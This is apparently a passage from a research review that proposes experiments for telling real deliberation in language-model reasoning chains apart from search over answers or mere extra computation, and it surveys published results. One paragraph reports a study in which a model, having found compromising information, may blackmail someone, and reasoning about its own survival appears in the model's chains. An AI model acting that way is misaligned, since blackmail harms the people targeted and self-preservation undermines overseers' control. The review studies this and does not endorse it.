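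Using more judges doesn't always help either. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted as right by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Suppose half of the candidates are right, and replacing one judge with a majority vote raises the acceptance of right answers from 80% to 90% and of wrong ones from 30% to 40%. The share of accepted answers that are right falls from 73% to 69%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) adds that if wrong answers do enough harm, the best number of samples is zero.

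Selecting at every step works very well when errors are mostly independent. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a program solved a 20-disk puzzle that takes over a million moves without making a mistake. It chose each move by a vote among at least three sampled replies. A few moves needed many more rounds of voting than the rest, which suggests that some errors were correlated. With more such errors, the votes could have picked wrong moves.

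A model might also do this checking without help, by noticing and repairing bad steps as it writes. Each test below checks whether it does by comparing deliberation with two other explanations: search over finished answers, and extra computation, in which the additional tokens help regardless of their content.

### One long chain or many short ones

The most obvious test is to give a model a fixed number of tokens and vary how it uses them. It might write one chain of 8,000 tokens, 16 chains of 500 with a vote or a check at the end, or 8,000 tokens of filler. If later steps build on earlier ones, the long chain should do best on problems that need more steps than fit in 500 tokens. If the benefit comes from choosing among finished answers, the short chains should do at least as well. If only the amount of computation matters, all three should help about equally.

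In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compared long and short chains of thought on networks of points and links. Each problem contains two separate networks of the same shape, and the model must identify which of two end points is in the same network as the starting point. Each junction has a short route onwards, a long route and a dead end.

The researchers trained small four-layer transformers on this task. One was trained on examples that listed only the shortest path. Nothing showed in advance which route was short, so the model in effect guessed at every junction. With five sections, its chance of guessing right throughout was one in 768, and it never found a valid path in the test. Another model, trained on examples that recorded a whole search, including the wrong turns, solved every problem. The researchers also cut this model's chains short, sampled many of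 them, and used an exact check for whether any had reached an end point. One long chain still beat several short ones at every total number of tokens.

So a poor selector can't explain why the short chains lost. The winning chain was itself a search, as Newell and Simon would have expected, but unlike the losing method, it started each move from what it had already found.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also prove why voting fails here. They consider networks that consist of two simple paths and assume that a chain can look up the neighbors of only one point at a time. If a chain makes fewer lookups than about half the number of links in a path, it is right exactly half the time. They also show, under a standard conjecture about circuits, that a vote among any feasible number of very short chains stays close to chance, because counting votes is a shallow computation and can't make up for the depth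 the chains lack. Three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters gave similar results, and needed about a thousand tokens before voting helped.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found much the same on long tasks made up of many simple steps. The researchers sampled enough direct answers from Gemma 3 models to match the token count of a chain of thought, then took a vote among those answers. Voting helped a little, but the chain of thought helped far more.

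Other studies seem to show the opposite. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), several parallel chains within a budget of 16,000 tokens were about 22% more accurate than a single chain that the researchers lengthened by making the model think again. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) and *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) report that favoring the shortest of several chains is more efficient than an ordinary majority vote.

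These results are weaker evidence against deliberation than they appear. The model ended each parallel chain in these studies by itself, so each could contain all the steps the problem required. The model wouldn't have written the single long chain in the first study on its own. Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that once chains are long enough for the problem, extra samples become a better use of tokens than longer chains. A fair test therefore needs short chains that are too short for the required steps, and long chains that the model produces without being forced.

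Even with equal token counts, a long chain takes somewhat more computation than several short ones, because its later tokens have more earlier text to attend to. A long chain may also consist of several independent attempts written one after another, and an experimenter has to look at what individual steps do to find out whether it does.

### Changing one intermediate result

In the shuffled-cups example, the model writes after the third swap that the ball is under cup 4, and its final answer is cup 5. An experimenter changes the 4 to a 3, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. The two remaining swaps, of cups 3 and 4 and then of cups 3 and 5, would move the ball to cup 4 and leave it there. If later steps use the written result, the model should answer "cup 4". Any other new answer would show only that the edit had disrupted the model. If the tokens help only by providing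 extra computation, the edit should not favor any particular new answer. If the answer comes from a vote among many chains, editing one of them should almost never change it.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) ran this test in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, using chains of two to six lookups about invented words so that the model could not know the answers from training. When they edited one step in the text, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted new answer 88% of the time. They also left the text unchanged and replaced the model's activations at that step with those from a run in which the step had a different result. This produced the predicted answer 77% of the time, compared with 11% when they put the same activations in a random place.

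The researchers conclude that editing text overstates how much the answer depends on the step. The 77% figure may also be too low. Replacing activations in one layer leaves traces of the original word in the layers below, and even when the researchers used this method to replace the underlying fact in the prompt, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time. Most steps mattered under both methods. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share of steps that passed the activation test fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six.

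A single step can also change the next one in a specific way. *VERS* (2026) described a model's internal state in words, edited the description, and converted the edit into a small change to the activations. Adding doubt to the description raised the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 9% to 35%, while a random change of the same size did not.

In other studies, edits have much less effect. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, used tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate result into the answer, such as adding up the points on a grading checklist. They edited the checklist to see whether the grade followed, and did the same with step-by-step records of a short program's execution. On the program task, the largest Qwen3 model's answer agreed with its own record 74% of the time, but agreed both before and after the edit only 16% of the time.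 On the grading task, the same two figures were closer, at 83% and 70%.

The likely reason is that a strong model can work out what a short program does from the code and ignore the record, whereas it can't easily grade an answer without the checklist. The models also ran with their reasoning mode off, and some failures were arithmetic errors, since most of them disappeared when a program did the final calculation. So the study is better evidence of when a model needs its intermediate results than of whether it can use them.

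Redundancy between reasoning steps can also hide the effect of changing one. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced one step of a chain with a step from another problem and kept the rest. Accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, except on a logic task in which each step depends closely on the others, where it fell by nearly nine points. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also attributes a similar failure to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from the other steps even when an important one is gone.

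Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, found that the effect of editing a model's reasoning depended on how much of the original they left in place. Their agents had to archive unlocked files and never touch locked ones. Notices announced that a file's lock had changed, but not whether it was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B reasoning it had written for a version of the history in which a locked file was unlocked, it moved that file in 43 of 114 cases. It never did so with its own reasoning for the actual history. When they changed only the sentences about the lock, the action changed in just one case, because the later sentences already contained the plan and the model followed it.

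This study also compared reasoning with extra computation alone. Without reasoning, about half of the agent's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. With its own reasoning, the share fell to 6%, but with a row of dots as long as that reasoning, it was about the same as without reasoning. Reasoning about a different history didn't help.

The hardest confound is that a good reasoner ought to detect a planted error. If the model rereads the list of swaps, finds that the ball can't be under cup 3 and answers "cup 5", the edited step appears to have had no effect, even though the model checked it. Experimenters can hide the first three swaps when they edit the step, so that nothing in the prompt contradicts the planted error. They can also compare the model's answers after errors it could detect with its answers after errors it couldn't.

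Every edit needs a paraphrase as a control. Under all three explanations, rewriting the step as "the ball now sits beneath the fourth cup" should not change the answer. If it does, the model is reacting to unfamiliar text. Passing this control alone proves little, because a model that ignores all edits will also pass. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) gives a clear example from a model that reasons in its activations rather than in words. Late in training, the model answered 97% of problems correctly when an edit to the premises preserved the correct answer, but 21% when the edit changed it.

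### Letting the model write the replacement

Handwritten edits are also text the model would probably not have produced. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this problem by resampling. They go back to the start of a sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and keep the continuations whose first sentence means something different. If the final answers differ from those that followed the original sentence, the original sentence affected the answer.

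They applied this to 20 chains from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, one right and one wrong for each of ten mathematics problems. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than sentences that calculated. Forcing an early answer after each sentence had suggested the reverse, because a calculation produces the answer even when an earlier plan had made that calculation almost certain. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies the five digits by four to get 20, but the right answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. In a problem like this, the decision to question the multiplication matters more than the multiplication itself.

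As a check, the researchers stopped later text from attending to a given sentence and measured which later sentences changed. The results of the two methods correlated only modestly, at about 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences close together. The ranking of sentence types is tentative because the study used ten problems and mainly one model.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compares resampling a model's reasoning with editing it by hand. In its scenarios, a model finds compromising information about someone and may use it for blackmail. Sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from elsewhere, such as a doubt about the plan, usually had little effect on the final decision, while sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects.

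They also found that when they removed a sentence, the same point often reappeared a little later, so they kept resampling until it was gone from the whole chain. Plans were hard to remove, and removing them made a large difference. Removing statements about the model's own survival was easy and made almost no difference, although a reader might well take those statements for the motive. Earlier studies that removed a step once and saw no change may therefore have missed an effect.

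Resampling still can't fully replace an edit whose result is predicted, as in the cup test. Resampling shows that a sentence changes the answer, but a lucky hint would also change it. The cup test shows that the model used the sentence's content in the way the problem requires.

### A forced first answer

Psychologists ask people for a hurried answer and then a considered one, and often find that the two are the same. An experimenter could test a model similarly by forcing many immediate answers to each question, then letting the model reason and answer again. If the model deliberates, it should correct wrong first answers even on questions where the right answer hardly ever appeared among the immediate ones. Search over outputs can only return an answer that one of the samples contains. If extra computation alone explains the corrections, replacing the reasoning with a string of dots should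 produce just as many.

Dang and colleagues came close to running this test when they forced first guesses from DeepSeek-R1 and found that its reasoned answers, from separate runs, were right far more often. A comparison with search would also need the results of a vote among the guesses and of an exact check on them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), by contrast, attributes the gains from thinking mode mainly to the model already strongly favouring the answer before the first step, and much less to discovery during the reasoning. Both may be right about different questions, which is a reason to report the results by question and not as an average.

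The main confound is that a request for a second answer suggests that the first was wrong. A model that can see its first answer may also defend it. Collecting the two answers separately solves both problems, but then the experimenter isn't observing a model revise its answer.

This test doesn't reveal two systems, even in people. Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Computational models of dual system reasoning*, fitted six mathematical models to data from such experiments. In what they call preliminary results, the best model for about 70% of participants was one in which the same process, with the same settings, produced both answers.

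### A competing memory load

In people, the load of holding something else in mind disrupts slow thinking more than fast thinking. For a language model, the load could be a second set of cups whose positions it must also report at the end. The experimenter would add it to problems the model can solve only with a chain of thought and to problems it can solve without one. If the chain works as a limited working memory, the load should mainly hurt performance on the problems that need the chain, especially the longer ones. If the model is searching over outputs, the load should make each sample worse, and drawing more samples should make up for the loss. If the tokens only provide extra computation, there is no reason to expect the damage to depend on whether a problem needs intermediate results.

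Nobody seems to have run this test on reasoning models. Its main weakness is that longer prompts make models less reliable in general, so the control condition needs an equally long text that the model doesn't have to remember. A model can also write down the extra positions, which people in these experiments can't do.

In a related experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi deleted an agent's earlier reasoning from its prompt. This made little difference over eight turns as long as the agent reasoned afresh at each one, but over 16 turns the full record did help. Old notes could also do harm. When a file had just become locked, Qwen3-8B without fresh reasoning moved it in 10 of 75 cases if it had no notes, and in 31 if the file was still listed as unlocked in its notes. In this task, then, written reasoning mostly helped the agent work something out at the moment of action, which is more like deliberation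 than a memory store.

### Taking the selector away

One experiment keeps a system's candidate answers but replaces its selector with a random choice. If the selector is responsible for the system's accuracy, accuracy should fall to that of a single sample. A model that deliberates within each chain should still do well. Generating the candidates takes the same computation in both conditions, so extra computation alone gives no reason to expect a change.

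The effect of removing a vote among finished answers is already known. In Iyengar's study, a Llama 3 model solved 27% of mathematics problems per attempt and about 43% with a majority vote, while 98% of the problems had a correct answer somewhere among the samples. Removing the vote would lower accuracy by about 16 percentage points, and replacing it with a perfect selector would raise accuracy by about 55.

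Selection among unfinished chains is harder to assess. In *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026) had a model extend several partial solutions at once, score them, drop the weakest and copy the rest. The score depends on how much more probable the text is under the model when it follows an introduction describing the reasoning as excellent than when it follows one describing it as wrong. On a mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 33% with ordinary sampling and 64% with this method. But favoring more probable tokens, with no selection among solutions, gave 51%, so the scoring accounts for at most about 13 points of the gain. A stricter test would drop partial solutions at random and keep the rest of the procedure the same.

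Choosing randomly among a model's outputs can't remove selection that the model has learned to do within a chain. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a network that had learned to write only direct paths and repeatedly trained it on those of its own chains that passed an exact check. On problems with three sections, its rate of valid solutions rose from 21% to 92%. Selecting finished chains for training also made the network's chains longer and led it to backtrack, which the original examples never did. If such a model stays accurate without an outside selector, only edits to its steps can show whether backtracking contributes to that accuracy.

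### New problems of known depth

All of these tests work best on problems whose serial depth the experimenter knows. A failed edit on a problem the model could solve in a single pass doesn't show how the model handles problems it couldn't. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps, and calculates upper limits for Gemma 3 models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related measure, which in open models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly over recent years.

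An experimenter can generate fresh problems on both sides of such a limit and pair each one with a problem of equal length that needs little depth, as with the cups and the clock hand. A model that deliberates should keep solving the cup problems as they get deeper, using longer chains. If the model instead searches over chains of fixed length, the number of samples needed should rise steeply with depth, as it did for the model that guessed at every junction. Filler should help only with the clock problems, if at all.

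Small networks trained on cup-like problems behave as the deliberation account predicts, but large models might solve such problems by a shortcut. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that many practical problems are inherently serial, but concedes that this concerns the worst cases, and that a parallel method may solve most of the cases people meet. The theoretical upper limits on what a model can solve without a chain of thought also seem higher than what models reach in practice, since models seem to use far less depth than their layers allow. It is therefore safer to measure where a particular model fails without a chain of thought than to calculate where it must fail.

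### The predictions side by side

| Test | Deliberation | Search over finished answers | Extra computation only | Run so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long chain or many short ones, equal tokens | Long chain wins on deep problems | Short chains do at least as well, given a good selector | Long chain, short chains and filler help equally | Yes. Long chains win where short ones lack the necessary steps |
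| Change one intermediate result | Answer changes to the one the edit implies | Other samples outvote the edited chain | No specific change | Yes, with strong effects where the model needs the step |
| Paraphrase that result | No change | No change | No change | In related forms |
| Forced first answer, then a free one | Corrects errors even where first answers were almost never right | Returns only answers already among the samples | Filler corrects as many errors | Partly, in separate runs |
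| Competing memory load | Hurts mainly problems that need the chain | Hurts each sample, but more samples compensate | Damage doesn't depend on need for the chain | Apparently not |
| Remove the selector | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls to that of one sample | No change | Yes for votes, partly for unfinished chains |
| New problems of known depth | Chain grows with depth and accuracy holds | Samples needed rise steeply with depth | Helps only shallow problems | Yes, mainly in small networks |

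No single row is enough, because a long chain can win by containing more independent attempts, and a model can follow an edited step on a problem it could have solved without a chain. The word "deliberation" would be justified for a given model and kind of problem if four conditions were all met. First, the model fails the problems without a chain and with filler of equal length. Second, one long chain beats several shorter ones that use the same total number of tokens and have a good selector. Third, changing an intermediate result that the model can't check leads to the specific answer the new result implies, while paraphrasing it leaves the answer the same. Fourth, all of this remains true with no outside selector.

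The published results come from different models on different tasks. Qwen3-4B followed edits in lookups about invented words, while the advantage of long chains is clearest in four-layer networks and 32-billion-parameter models. Existing methods are enough to run all four tests on one model with the cup problem.

Forcing a model to give a first answer and adding a memory load would help test the stronger claim that its deliberation resembles human deliberation. A model could track cups perfectly and pass the four tests without showing any sign of a limited working memory or of a tempting answer that it had to overcome.

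If a system passes the edit test but loses its accuracy when its selector is removed, as a tree search might, the system as a whole deliberates and the model inside it only proposes steps. Newell and Simon would readily have called that process problem solving.
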